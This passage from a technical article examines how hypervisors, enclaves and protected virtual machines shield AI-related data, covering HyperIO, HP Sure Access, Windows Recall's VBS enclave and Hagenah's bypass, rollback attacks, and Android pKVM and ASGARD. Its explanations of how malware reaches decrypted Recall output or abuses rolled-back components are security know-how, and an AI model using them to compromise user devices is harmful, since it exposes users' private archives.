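The researchers also wrote a Firefox extension called FireSafe, which lets a website request confidential input. The user clicks a field, types in text mode and presses scroll lock. HyperIO encrypts the text so that only the website's server can decrypt it, then passes the result to Firefox. Neither the browser nor Windows has access to the original text. A server can send confidential text to the user in the same way. An AI service could exchange prompts and answers like this if its operator added support, but the user would see only unformatted text on an otherwise empty screen.

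Kiperberg and Zaidenberg tested HyperIO against four keyloggers, none of which recorded the keystrokes. Four screen-capture programs kept recording the normal Windows picture instead of the text that the user saw. These were off-the-shelf programs such as OBS Studio and Spyrix Free Keylogger, so the tests are weak evidence of how well HyperIO would resist kernel-level malware written to defeat it.

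HyperIO slowed Windows by only 0.4% to 6% in six of seven tests from PCMark, a standard benchmark. The paper gives an average of about 2.9%, but the six results average 3.4%. In the seventh test, video conferencing, Windows ran 8% faster with HyperIO, so random variation may be as large as the effect. VirtualBox, a conventional hypervisor, slowed Windows by 39% on average, but its virtual machine had only half as much memory. The researchers ran Windows inside VMware rather than directly on a PC, so results on real hardware could differ. For HP's product, the only evidence is Pratt's assurance to BetaNews that a typical laptop can run tens of virtual machines "without noticeable performance impact".

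HyperIO works only with keyboards that use the old PS/2 interface. These include the built-in keyboards of many laptops but no USB keyboards. Kiperberg and Zaidenberg suggest that later work by Zhou and colleagues could make it possible to support USB keyboards. Fidelius instead puts a separate device between the computer and its keyboard and monitor. It can show confidential text in its normal place on a web page, but it requires buying and installing the extra hardware.

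### SEC Consult's tests and HP's reply

SEC Consult tested Sure Access Enterprise in September 2022 and published its findings in April 2025, after a year and a half of discussions with HP. No other independent test appears to be public. Hirschberger reports no way to read the protected virtual machine's memory, record its keystrokes or capture its display. This is mildly reassuring, but Hirschberger does not say how much effort went into trying.

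The problems were in the software around the virtual machine. Companies manage the product from a central server, the HP Wolf Security Controller, which sends each PC the remote connections its user may open. The server that SEC Consult tested did not check who was contacting it, so an attacker on the company's network could obtain connections intended for other users or send the server false logs. A local administrator could switch off the protection on a PC by clicking "Disable". An attacker with those rights could disable the product and then forge logs that showed it still running. The product also recognised remote desktop programs only by their file names, so a renamed copy would connect from ordinary Windows without protection.

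HP did not release a patch. It responded that the findings were matters of configuration, known limitations or outside the product's scope. Companies are supposed to require a digital certificate from every PC that contacts the server, which HP says prevents several of the attacks. HP also told SEC Consult that Sure Access Enterprise isn't designed to guarantee the service's availability on the PC or to defend against malicious server administrators.

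Bromium promoted Protected App in 2018 as a defence against "even malicious administrators". The "Disable" button doesn't strictly contradict this, because turning off the product doesn't reveal what was in the virtual machine. But kernel-level malware has at least an administrator's power. If it disables the product, the lawyer may find that the protected browser no longer opens and use the ordinary one instead, where the malware can read everything. Becan's separate network would prevent this if the company controls the AI server and can make it refuse connections from ordinary Windows. A public chatbot usually accepts any browser with the right password.

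## Windows Recall: screen history inside a hypervisor-protected enclave

Recall is a Windows 11 feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets the user search the screenshots later. Someone who types "red barn" might find a holiday listing they looked at in the spring. Recall's AI runs on the PC itself, so the feature works only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a neural processing unit capable of at least 40 trillion operations per second. Unlike HP's product, which protects a conversation with a remote server and keeps little on the PC, Recall builds a local archive of almost everything its user has looked at, including messages, bank statements and conversations with chatbots.

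### Why Microsoft withdrew the first version

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024. The first version kept the screenshots and the text extracted from them in an unencrypted database, and Alexander Hagenah, a security specialist, released a tool called TotalRecall that copied it. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, tested Recall against an off-the-shelf infostealer, a common type of malware that collects passwords and files. The infostealer did not need administrator rights. In a passage reproduced on the blog mjtsai, Beaumont reports that Microsoft's security software detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the Recall data had been stolen.

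Microsoft pulled Recall in June 2024. Microsoft promised in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* to encrypt the snapshots and decrypt them only when the user signs in with Windows Hello, the face, fingerprint or PIN check built into Windows. According to a timeline by Voss, Microsoft released a redesigned preview in November 2024 and the general version in April 2025. Recall is now off unless the user turns it on.

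### Two trust levels in one Windows

The redesign also relies on virtualisation-based security (VBS), which Microsoft introduced with Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016, because encryption alone would not have kept kernel-level malware out of the archive. Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, runs beneath Windows and divides it into two virtual trust levels (VTLs). The ordinary Windows kernel, its drivers and the user's applications run in the normal level, VTL0, while a smaller secure kernel and a few programs run in the secure level, VTL1. Quarkslab's *A virtual journey from hardware virtualization to Hyper-V's virtual trust levels* explains that this takes the ordinary kernel out of the chain of trust, which limits the damage when an attacker exploits a flaw in it.

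Microsoft's specification allows for 16 levels, each more privileged than the one below, but Hyper-V has so far implemented only two. Each level has its own memory permissions, which the hypervisor manages.

Suppose the everyday system in the toy computer is Windows, whose kernel numbers its pages from 0 to 399. Hyper-V sets aside the last 20 for the secure level and keeps separate permissions for each level:

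| Page numbers in Windows | Real pages | Normal level | Secure level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–379 | 100–479 | Can read and write | Can read and write |
| 380–399 | 480–499 | No access | Can read and write |

Suppose malware in the Windows kernel maps its virtual page 7 to page 385 and tries to access it. The processor checks the hypervisor's permissions for the normal level, finds that they forbid access, and passes control to Hyper-V. If the secure kernel tries to access the same page, the processor applies the secure level's permissions and allows it. The malware cannot change the permissions because they are in the hypervisor's own memory.

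The hypervisor can also block writes to a page while allowing reads. Slides by Amazon Web Services (2024) show a page that the kernel's own table marks as writable and the hypervisor's table marks as read-only. Writes to the page fail because the processor requires both tables to permit an access. Windows uses this to prevent malware from altering the kernel's code in memory. The IOMMU prevents devices from using DMA to access the secure level's pages, according to arteiii's description of the design.

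The two levels take turns on the same processor cores. When normal Windows needs something from the secure level, it makes a "VTL call", and Hyper-V switches the core to that level. Saenz Julienne's *Introducing Core Building Blocks for Hyper-V VSM Emulation* describes the levels as independent execution contexts, each with its own processor state and its own view of memory. Hyper-V resumes the secure level where it last stopped, so malware that requests a switch cannot choose which secure instruction runs next.

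### Credential Guard

Microsoft first used this design in Credential Guard, which protects login credentials. Windows keeps secrets in memory so that users can open shared folders or connect to other servers without retyping a password. Attackers who gained administrator privileges on one PC would steal these secrets and use them to move through the rest of a company's network. Credential Guard moves the secrets into an isolated process in the secure level. When Windows has to prove the user's identity to a server, that process computes a response and passes only the response to the rest of Windows.

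Saenz Julienne notes that Credential Guard is on by default in Windows 11 and that some industries are starting to require it. *Enabling Hyper-V’s Virtual Secure Mode in KVM* (Saenz Julienne and Orazgaliyeva, 2023) lists Secure Boot and a processor from about 2018 or later as mandatory for Credential Guard, and a Trusted Platform Module as only recommended.

Malware can still misuse the credentials by sending requests from the infected PC, but it can't extract them. Recall is harder to protect this way because it has to show users the screenshots they search for, so they must leave the secure level.

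### What runs in Recall's enclave

Recall's protected part is a VBS enclave, which Microsoft's *VBS enclaves* defines as an isolated region of an ordinary application's address space that neither the application nor the rest of the system can read. The application loads the enclave and calls functions in it, but the enclave's code and data belong to the secure level. The secure kernel checks the code's integrity before running it.

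Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes which parts of Recall run inside the hypervisor-protected enclave. Suppose a user opens a payslip on Monday, malware takes over the Windows kernel on Wednesday, and the user searches for the payslip on Friday.

| Step | What happens | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A background process, the Snapshot Service, saves a picture of the screen | Normal level |
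| Indexing | AI models extract the text and turn text and image into vectors for searching | Enclave, if Microsoft's general description applies to the models |
| Encryption | Recall encrypts the snapshot with its own key, and encrypts the vectors | Enclave |
| Storage | The encrypted data goes onto the PC's disk | Normal level |
| Unlocking | The user signs in with Windows Hello, which authorises the enclave to use the keys | Both levels |
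| Search | Recall compares the query with the stored vectors | Enclave |
| Release | The Snapshot Service receives the matching results | Normal level, in a protected process |
| Display | The Recall app shows the payslip | Normal level |

The enclave can't protect the screen at the moment of capture, because normal Windows has to draw it. Malware already running on Monday could have taken its own screenshot of the payslip. The enclave is meant to stop malware that arrives on Wednesday from reading the saved image of Monday's screen.

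Indexing makes the archive searchable by meaning. It represents the content of each picture or piece of text as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Similar content produces similar numbers, so a search for "salary" can find a payslip on which that word never appears. Because the vectors reveal something about what was on the screen, Recall encrypts them too and runs every search inside the enclave.

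Microsoft says the services that operate on screenshots run in the enclave, but it does not explain the role of the neural processing unit, which is normally controlled by a driver in the Windows kernel. If the models use the chip in the normal way, each new screenshot passes through memory that kernel-level malware can read, though the malware would learn little from this that it couldn't learn by watching the screen.

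Malware can copy or delete the encrypted snapshots on the disk, but each has its own key, which only the enclave can use. Recall seals these keys with another key derived from the Trusted Platform Module and ties them to the user's Windows Hello identity, so copied snapshots can't be decrypted on another computer. Changing Recall's security settings requires the user's authorisation, and if the enclave detects tampering, it restores the secure defaults.

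The malware can't read the payslip until Friday, when the user signs in and searches. The enclave then decrypts what it needs, finds the payslip and passes it to the Snapshot Service, a protected process that other programs may not inspect. But the ordinary Windows kernel enforces that rule, and here the malware controls the kernel, so it can read the payslip in the Snapshot Service or in the Recall app. Microsoft acknowledges that the app runs outside the enclave and calls it "untrusted in this architecture".

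The authorisation expires after a while and the enclave limits the rate of requests, so malware that floods it with queries during the session should not get unlimited answers. Microsoft also lets users exclude particular apps and websites, and a filter is supposed to keep passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers out of the archive, though it works unevenly. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* summarises an August 2025 test by The Register in which Recall left out a bank's routing and account numbers but saved screens showing the balance and deposits.

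### How an enclave differs from a virtual machine

Windows Central described the enclave as "essentially a secure virtual machine". This fairly describes how the hypervisor protects the enclave's memory, but an enclave differs from a virtual machine in several ways that matter for an AI application.

Hyper-V isolates environments from one another in partitions. Each virtual machine has its own partition, with its own memory and virtual devices. BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, explains that Windows' two trust levels share the root partition, which also manages all the others. An enclave therefore doesn't need a second copy of Windows, a disk image or a fixed block of several gigabytes of memory. It also has no screen, keyboard or network card, and must rely on normal Windows for these.

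The isolation in Windows is one-way, because the secure kernel has full access to the normal level's memory, whereas in Qubes neither the mail qube nor the model qube can read the other's memory. An attacker who took over the secure kernel would therefore control everything on the PC, which gives Microsoft good reason to keep that kernel small.

An enclave still protects better against malware in the Windows kernel than an ordinary Hyper-V virtual machine, which is about as exposed to its host as a KVM guest. Hyper-V's second trust level prevents Windows from accessing the enclave's memory, and Google's pKVM similarly protects the memory of whole virtual machines from the host on Android phones.

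Microsoft opened enclaves to other developers in 2024, so a chatbot's developer could use one to store access tokens or a user's past conversations. A large language model would be a poor fit because an enclave has no driver for the graphics processor or neural processing unit. The model would have to run on the CPU, or its weights and prompts would have to leave the enclave for a chip that normal Windows controls.

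### Rolled-back components and flaws in the secure level

An attacker who can't break into the current secure kernel may be able to replace it with an older one. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Alon Leviev of SafeBreach demonstrated that an administrator could return parts of Windows, including the hypervisor, the secure kernel and Credential Guard, to earlier versions with known flaws. Windows accepted the old files because they carried genuine Microsoft signatures, and it continued to report that it was fully up to date. An attacker could then use a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed to reach what the secure level was protecting.

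Microsoft treated this as a vulnerability, because even an administrator should not be able to reach the secure level. That same month, it published a revocation policy that makes a PC refuse to load the outdated versions. Organisations had to turn the policy on themselves, and Microsoft warned them to test it first, because it is hard to reverse and can prevent older recovery disks from starting. In October 2024, Microsoft patched a related flaw that could let a less privileged user cause a rollback. But it did not consider an administrator's control over the update process a vulnerability in itself. It later applied the same reasoning to the Defender clean-up driver.

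Current versions of the secure level have also had flaws. Microsoft patched several in virtualisation-based security and its enclaves during 2025, including in January and July, and another, which it rated critical, in January 2026. An attacker already running code on the PC could have used them to gain higher privileges. Microsoft's public notices give too little detail to tell whether any of them would have exposed Recall's data.

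Enclaves are difficult to program safely because they take requests from software they cannot trust. In *Everything Old Is New Again*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Watson (2025) warns developers that an enclave creates a new trust boundary with the process around it. Suppose an application asks its enclave to encrypt some text and supplies the address where the enclave should write the result. Malware can't write to the enclave's memory itself, but it can substitute an address inside the enclave, and an enclave that doesn't check the address will overwrite its own data. Checking the address helps only if the enclave first makes a private copy of it, since malware could otherwise change the address between the check and the write.

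The hypervisor can't prevent mistakes like these, because the enclave is only using memory it is allowed to use. Every enclave developer has to avoid them, including Microsoft with Recall.

### Hagenah's 2026 finding

In 2026, Hagenah found a way to get Recall's data without attacking the enclave. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Hagenah considers the encryption sound and the enclave "rock solid". But after the user signs in, Recall passes decrypted screenshots, text and other details to the process that draws the timeline. That process runs outside the enclave and lacks the Snapshot Service's protection, so malware with only the user's own rights can read what it receives. Hagenah published a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, to demonstrate this.

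The attack is much easier than the ones the enclave was built to stop, because malware that arrives in an attachment would not have to escalate its privileges. It does need the user to sign in, but according to Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026), malware can make the genuine Windows Hello prompt appear, and some users will probably respond to it out of habit. Windows Central's *Why this Windows Recall feature raises real security questions* quotes Hagenah's explanation that the tool doesn't bypass Windows Hello but "makes the user do it". The same article reports that access can last long after the user has stopped using Recall, so the time limit may not help much.

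Hagenah's tool could do some things without a sign-in: retrieve the most recent snapshots and some details about the database, and delete the whole archive. Deleting the archive reveals nothing, but it would prevent an investigator from using Recall to reconstruct an attack. Retrieving the recent snapshots seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement that snapshots are available only after the user authenticates.

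Beaumont tested the new version separately. On 11 March, a month before Hagenah's tool came out, Beaumont posted that an ordinary user process could read the database and that no security software had raised an alert. CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) quotes the post.

### Microsoft's reply

Hagenah sent Microsoft the findings and source code on 6 March 2026. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, concluding that the behaviour was within Recall's documented design and did not bypass a security boundary. David Weston, a Microsoft vice-president responsible for security, later called the access "consistent with intended protections and existing controls". The general argument is that Windows deliberately lets a user's programs interact with one another. Antivirus software, screen readers and many other tools depend on this.

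Hagenah answered by citing Microsoft's description of the redesign. In 2024, the company wrote that the time limit on authorisation "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along'" when a user signs in. Hagenah maintains that the tool rides along in exactly this way, and finds it worrying that Microsoft says this is by design.

Microsoft is right that nobody broke into the enclave, and its position on programs that belong to the same user is long-standing. The same malware could also read the user's documents and browser sessions. But Recall gives it more to steal. Malware that watches the screen sees only what the user looks at from then on, whereas Recall's archive can go back months and is already organized for searching. Microsoft also promised protection against malware that exploits the user's own authentication to steal data, and Hagenah's results suggest that Recall provides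 little.

Hagenah told CSO Online that the short-term fix was to harden the display process so that the user's other programs can't tamper with it. This would block the technique Hagenah demonstrated but do little against kernel-level malware, because the compromised kernel would be enforcing the protection. One of Hagenah's longer-term suggestions, drawing the timeline in a protected process, has the same weakness.

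The other suggestion was to assemble the picture without letting the raw data leave the trust boundary. This could work even if malware controlled the kernel, provided the secure level had its own route to the screen. HP claims to have something like it, and HyperIO achieved it for plain text. To display a scrolling timeline of full-colour screenshots, Microsoft would probably have to put at least part of a graphics driver in the secure level, which would add a lot of code to the part of Windows it most needs to keep small.

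### Recall since April 2026

Microsoft does not appear to have changed the display process. The BL:UF, a small news site, reported no shift in the company's position as of late September 2026. Hagenah says publishing the tool gave security software makers a chance to detect the technique before criminals adopted it. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) states that malicious hackers have already written code to steal Recall's snapshots, but gives no example of an attack on a real user. Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall at the time of that article, and only some of their owners will have turned it on. Stealing snapshots may therefore not yet be worth most criminals' effort, though a journalist or executive who uses Recall is a more likely target.

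Recall's future is unclear. In January 2026, according to GeekWire, the journalist Zac Bowden reported that Microsoft was rethinking Recall as part of a retreat from its AI push in Windows 11. In October, *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) described a memory app that Microsoft was testing, which saves only the content that the user selects. Such an archive would give malware less to steal, however well Microsoft isolates it. *Windows 11* (2026), a brief German news item from November, suggests that Microsoft still plans to offer Recall more widely after some changes.

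## Android: protected virtual machines and Google's on-device AI

Android phones can use a hypervisor called pKVM (protected kernel-based virtual machine) to hide a whole virtual machine from their main operating system. pKVM is part of the Android Virtualization Framework (AVF), Google's software for starting such machines and communicating with them. Unlike an enclave in Windows, a protected virtual machine has its own kernel, so it could hold a complete AI application. Google's own documents don't confirm claims on some websites that its Gemini models already run this way on phones.

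### A small hypervisor under a large kernel

pKVM extends KVM, which normally leaves every guest open to the host's kernel. The Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture* explains how a phone separates the two at startup. A single file contains both Android's kernel and pKVM. The bootloader checks the file and starts the kernel at EL2, the hypervisor's privilege level. The kernel leaves the hypervisor's code there, drops to EL1 and finishes booting. From then on, as Google engineer Perret (2022), in *Protected KVM on arm64*, puts it, the host is untrusted. It can communicate with EL2 only through hypercalls, which are requests to the hypervisor. Malware that later takes over Android's kernel gets EL1 privileges and no more.

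Ordinary KVM turns off second-stage translation while the host is running, so the host can reach all of the phone's memory. pKVM keeps it on while Android, the host, is running, but only to allow or block access. It doesn't renumber Android's pages, so Android's page 540 is also physical page 540.

Scheduling and interrupt handling stay in Android's untrusted kernel, and an Android program outside the kernel provides most of the virtual devices, which keeps the trusted part small. The Android Open Source Project's *Security* page puts it at roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with 20 million for the whole Linux kernel. Google is supporting academic efforts to prove mathematically that pKVM isolates memory correctly. However, phone makers can add their own modules at EL2, such as IOMMU drivers, and a flaw in one could be as serious as a flaw in pKVM. The trusted computing base also includes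 the bootloader and the firmware at EL3.

### Who owns each page

Suppose the toy computer is a phone. pKVM keeps pages 0 to 99, and Android owns the other 600 at startup. Android then starts a virtual machine for an AI application. When the virtual machine first uses an address with no memory behind it, pKVM passes control to Android, which picks a free page and donates it. pKVM checks that Android owns the page, removes it from Android's table and adds it to the virtual machine's. For page 540, the full sequence might look like this:

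| Event | Android's access | Virtual machine's access |
|---|---|---|
| Phone starts | Owns the page | None |
| Android donates the page | None | Owns the page |
| Virtual machine shares it | Can read and write | Still owns the page |
| Virtual machine stops sharing it | None | Owns the page |
| Virtual machine shuts down | None, until pKVM wipes the page | None |
| Android reclaims the page | Owns a blank page | None |

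If malware tries to read page 540 after the donation, the processor finds no valid entry and passes control to pKVM. pKVM looks up the page's owner and returns an error because the owner isn't Android. Android then kills the program responsible, or crashes if its own kernel made the attempt. The malware might instead start a second virtual machine and try to donate page 540 to it, but pKVM rejects the donation because Android no longer owns the page.

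After a protected virtual machine shuts down, Android has to reclaim its pages one at a time, because code at EL2 can't be interrupted and wiping several gigabytes at once would tie up a processor core. If the phone restarts before Android has reclaimed every page, it wipes all protected memory before Android's bootloader runs. A running virtual machine can also return pages it no longer needs.

Android can also share or lend pages to TrustZone, a secure area of Arm processors where phones run copy protection, cryptography and similar software. Malware could use TrustZone to get around pKVM. Software in TrustZone may be able to read page 540 even though Android can't, so malware could send it a request to process a "buffer" at that address and return the result. pKVM prevents this by intercepting Android's requests to TrustZone and checking the ownership of the pages involved.

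Devices could get around the page tables in a similar way, so pKVM needs an IOMMU in front of every device capable of DMA. Android still handles tasks such as powering the IOMMUs on and off, so the IOMMUs have to keep enforcing pKVM's rules even if malware resets them.

### Starting a protected virtual machine

Memory isolation protects a secret that a virtual machine already has, but the machine also has to get that secret safely. Android sets up the virtual machine's memory and devices and loads its software, so an infected Android could supply a doctored kernel. It also can't deliver a key without being able to copy it. Google's solution is a small program called pvmfw, the protected virtual machine firmware:

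1. When the phone starts, the bootloader loads pvmfw, checks it, and attaches secrets derived from the phone's hardware.
2. pKVM makes that memory inaccessible to Android for as long as the phone is on.
3. When an app requests a protected virtual machine, a program called crosvm, which runs in Android, arranges its memory and loads a kernel.
4. pKVM copies pvmfw into the virtual machine and runs it before anything else. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* states that Android cannot prevent this step.
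5. pvmfw checks the virtual devices and the kernel's signature. If anything is wrong, it stops the startup.
6. pvmfw derives secrets for this particular virtual machine, wipes its own secrets from memory and starts the kernel.

The kernel is usually part of Microdroid, a cut-down version of Android that Google provides for protected virtual machines.

The secrets come from a scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). Each stage of startup combines the secret it received with measurements of the next stage to produce a new secret. A modified kernel would fail the signature check, and even if it passed, it would get a different secret. At its first startup, each virtual machine also generates a random value that goes into its secret, so two virtual machines running identical software can't read each other's data.

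The virtual machine derives keys from this secret to encrypt its storage. Android holds the encrypted files but can't read them. Malware can still replace part of the storage with an older copy, because the encryption has no rollback protection for individual blocks. If an AI assistant used this storage for the list of apps it may control, malware might be able to restore a permission the user had withdrawn. Other changes to the storage turn the affected data into garbage. Model weights are easier to protect if the developer ships them in a signed, read-only image, because Microdroid reports an error when it reads an altered part.

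An attacker might also try to start an older version of the whole virtual machine with a known flaw, much as Leviev did with Windows. Current versions of pvmfw can block this for some virtual machines and leave the guest to block it in others.

DICE also produces a chain of certificates for attestation, which a developer's server could check before sending the key to an encrypted model. If the owner unlocks the phone to install a different operating system, the phone erases the user's data and invalidates its virtual machines' secrets. The certificate chain then shows that the phone is unlocked, so the server can refuse to send the key.

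### How an app communicates with it

An Android service called VirtualizationService starts and stops protected virtual machines. According to Android Open Source Project documentation, an app communicates with a running one mostly through Binder, the same system that Android apps use to call one another.

Suppose an assistant app asks a model in a protected virtual machine to summarize a private message. Android puts the message into a fixed area of memory that it shares with the virtual machine. The virtual machine copies the message into its private memory, where the model processes it, then puts the summary into the shared area for the app to collect. Using a fixed area prevents accidental leaks. pKVM can share only whole pages, so if the virtual machine shared the page where it kept a short message, it would expose everything else on that page.

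Device emulation could also leak data to the host. When an ordinary KVM guest accesses an address with no memory behind it, KVM may pass the contents of a processor register to the host so that the host can imitate a device. In a protected virtual machine, that register might hold part of a key. pKVM therefore treats such an access as a fatal error unless the virtual machine has declared in advance that the address belongs to a device.

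Malware in Android's kernel can still intercept the message, the summary, the user's taps on the screen and the audio from the microphone, because they all pass through Android. The virtual machine can protect the weights, stored conversations, access tokens and anything it receives from elsewhere over an encrypted connection.

### What an infected Android still controls

| Android's job | What malware can do with it | What limits the damage |
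|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and interrupts | Slow the virtual machine down or never run it | pKVM keeps its memory and processor state private |
| Supplying memory | Refuse it, or shut the virtual machine down | pKVM wipes pages before Android gets them back |
| Storage | Delete data or restore old blocks | Encryption and signed images |
| Network | Block or delay traffic and observe its size and timing | Encryption that starts inside the virtual machine |
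| Passing on requests | Pose as the app and send its own requests | The virtual machine's own checks |

Developers need to take particular care over which requests an AI application accepts. Android normally allows only VirtualizationService to open a connection to a protected virtual machine, but the Android Open Source Project acknowledges that this rule fails once malware controls the host. If the virtual machine holds a searchable archive of the user's messages and answers any question about them, malware could request the messages. As with Recall, isolation offers little protection if the virtual machine gives its data to anyone who can imitate the app.

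Only apps signed with the same key as the phone's system software can request permission to create a protected virtual machine, and the virtual machine's kernel needs a signature from Google or the phone's maker. An independent developer therefore can't put a chatbot in a protected virtual machine on an ordinary phone. Google and the manufacturers decide which AI features get this protection.

### Private Compute Core and Gemini Nano

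Google's longest-standing protection for AI on phones is Private Compute Core, which arrived with Android 12 in 2021. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) lists several features that use it. Live Caption transcribes speech, Now Playing identifies music in the background, and Smart Reply suggests answers to messages. These features can use very personal data, including the contents of the screen and sound from the microphone, so Android doesn't let them connect to the internet directly and limits which other apps they can communicate with. An open-source app handles their network connections, so outsiders can examine what it can send.

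These rules protect the data from other apps and limit how much reaches Google. But Android enforces them, so kernel-level malware can read Smart Reply's memory just as it can read any other program's. CCStartup's *Google explains how Android’s Private Compute Core works* (2021) reports that Dianne Hackborn, a long-time Android developer at Google, said Private Compute Core has nothing to do with running virtual machines.

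Google has kept adding to Private Compute Core. Its *android.app.privatecompute* documentation indicates that the system in Android 17 can reject a request to send data out if it detects sensitive content. Android Authority's *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside your phone's secure* (2026) describes a test version from August 2026 that lets users log whatever leaves Private Compute Core. Malware in the kernel could bypass the check and falsify the log.

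Gemini Nano, Google's language model for phones, runs in a system service called AICore. Google (2024) described AICore as compliant with Private Compute Core, and Google's developer documentation says that AICore is isolated from most other apps, with a few exceptions for system software. This is also process isolation, and Google does not claim in either source that it protects Gemini Nano from a compromised kernel.

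### What Google says about Gemini Intelligence

In May 2026 Google introduced Gemini Intelligence, a set of features that fill in forms, operate apps and offer suggestions based on what the user is doing. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* says the company uses "Private Compute Core, Private AI Compute, or protected KVM" to safeguard ambient data, the information that proactive features such as Magic Cue pick up in the background. Private AI Compute processes data on Google's servers.

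The "or" matters because, of the three technologies, only pKVM is designed to protect data on the phone from a compromised Android kernel, and Google doesn't specify which data pKVM protects. *Google Details Security and Privacy Framework for Gemini Intelligence on Android* (Webster, 2026) describes a graphic from the announcement that lists server, process and hardware isolation alongside the three technologies. The graphic seems to pair protected virtual machines with hardware isolation and Private Compute Core with process isolation, but it doesn't show where Gemini runs.

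Some other sites are much more definite. TaxHeal's *Security at the Core* claims that Android 17 processes sensitive AI actions inside pKVM, where malware in the operating system can't spy on the local Gemini model. Tech-ish (2026) says pKVM lets Gemini handle data on the phone without giving the rest of the system access to it.

The confusion may come from Google's hardware and software requirements for Gemini Intelligence. In May, Google's Android website listed AVF and pKVM among them, and 9to5Google later found both still there. A phone therefore had to include the hypervisor, but that doesn't mean Gemini runs on it. A shorter version of Google's list omits AVF and pKVM, along with the requirements for five Android upgrades and six years of security updates. It is unclear whether Google dropped these requirements or just shortened the list.

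On this evidence, pKVM may protect some of the background data that features like Magic Cue use. Google's documents don't support the claim that Gemini itself runs in a protected virtual machine. A user whose phone has kernel-level malware should assume that the malware can read what they type to Gemini and Gemini's answers. This would be true even if the model were isolated.

An earlier, confirmed use of AVF was isolated compilation, which translates Android's software into machine code where the main system can't tamper with it. Qualcomm, which makes processors for many Android phones, says this was the first use of AVF on commercial devices.

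### Access to the AI chip

Phones run most AI models on an accelerator, so a protected virtual machine without one would have to run its model more slowly on the CPU. AVF can pass devices through to a virtual machine. The Android Open Source Project's *Getting started with device assignment* explains that the phone's maker lists the devices available for passthrough and describes them to the bootloader. pvmfw then checks that the virtual machine received the devices it was supposed to. The document's examples are simple devices such as a light sensor, an LED and a random number generator, and do not include a GPU or NPU. In Android 15, apps could not request a device, and developers could test the feature only from a command line.

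Android 17 comes with a separate document about device assignment under pKVM, so development has continued. But neither Google's account of Gemini Intelligence nor its device assignment instructions show that a protected virtual machine on a retail phone can use the AI chip (NPU). Researchers have connected an NPU to a protected virtual machine on a development platform, which suggests that the obstacles are practical.

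One obstacle to letting a virtual machine control the NPU directly is that some IOMMUs can only allow or block access to a page, not translate its number. A virtual machine's memory is usually scattered across the phone's physical memory, so if its driver directed the NPU to page 40, the NPU would access physical page 40 instead of the virtual machine's own page 40. Arm's standard SMMU can translate page numbers.

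Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference describe two more problems. The virtual machine needs proof that Android gave it the real device, and something has to clear the device after use. pKVM relies on the manufacturers' drivers at EL2 for this, which could make the hypervisor considerably larger.

Memory may also be a constraint. Android can't move donated pages to storage when memory runs short, so a large model would occupy its full share until the virtual machine shut down or returned some pages.

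### The SESIP certificate

On 12 August 2025, Google announced in *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level* (2025) that pKVM had passed Level 5, the highest level of the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms (SESIP). Google says that Level 5 includes the international Common Criteria standard's toughest penetration testing, which measures resistance to skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. The testing firm DEKRA evaluated pKVM, and TrustCB, which runs the certification scheme, issued the certificate.

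DEKRA's *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025) adds that the firm built its own tools to analyse pKVM at the kernel level and that the evaluation "comprised software only". The certificate therefore doesn't show that a particular phone's processor, IOMMUs or firmware are secure, though pKVM depends on all of them.

The certificate also doesn't cover Gemini or any other AI application. Google says in its announcement that Android is now "positioned to" support AI that works with very personal data, which describes a future use. Google plans to require manufacturers to use isolation of the same standard for some security functions. The certificate doesn't extend to other hypervisors either, such as Qualcomm's Gunyah, which Qualcomm has used in place of pKVM. Gunyah handles scheduling itself at EL2, while pKVM leaves scheduling to Android.

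### Flaws since the certificate

Four months after Google's announcement, the Android Open Source Project's December *Android Security Bulletin* (2025) listed four critical flaws, three in pKVM and one in IOMMU code, that could let an attacker gain higher privileges.

Three more pKVM flaws became public in March 2026. *CVE-2026-0028* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an arithmetic error in the function that shares Android's pages with a guest. The error could make pKVM write outside the intended memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0029* (2026) describes a mistake in setting up a new virtual machine. Both flaws scored 8.4 out of 10 for severity. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-36920* (2026) describes the third flaw, which was in the code that manages the hypervisor's own memory.

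These notices mention no attacks on users and don't state whether the faulty code was in the version that DEKRA tested. If it was, one of the most rigorous evaluations available missed several serious flaws in a program of about 10,000 lines. If developers added the code later, the certificate is weak evidence that the pKVM on a phone today is secure.

The vulnerability database GCVE lists another flaw, in how pKVM checks requests to share memory with TrustZone. An attacker must already be running code in Android's kernel to exploit it, but can then corrupt the hypervisor reliably, because the attack does not depend on precise timing or guessing memory addresses. pKVM exists to contain attackers who already have kernel access, so that requirement does not make the flaw less urgent, as it would in most software.

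Android's kernel and pKVM are in the same file, so one update can fix both. Google publishes the fixes, but each manufacturer decides when to deliver them. A phone is safe from the December flaws only if its security patch level is 5 December 2025 or later.

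## ASGARD: giving a protected virtual machine its own AI accelerator

ASGARD is an extension of pKVM that lets a neural network run in a protected virtual machine and still use a phone's AI accelerator. Google's public documents don't show that any retail phone can do this. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Yonsei University in South Korea got the system working on a development board. The board runs Android 13 on a Rockchip RK3588S, a 2021 processor with a built-in AI accelerator (NPU).

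The neural networks in the tests are far smaller than a chatbot's. They identify objects in photos or process a few words of text, and each virtual machine has only 512 MB of memory.

### The attacker and the trusted parts

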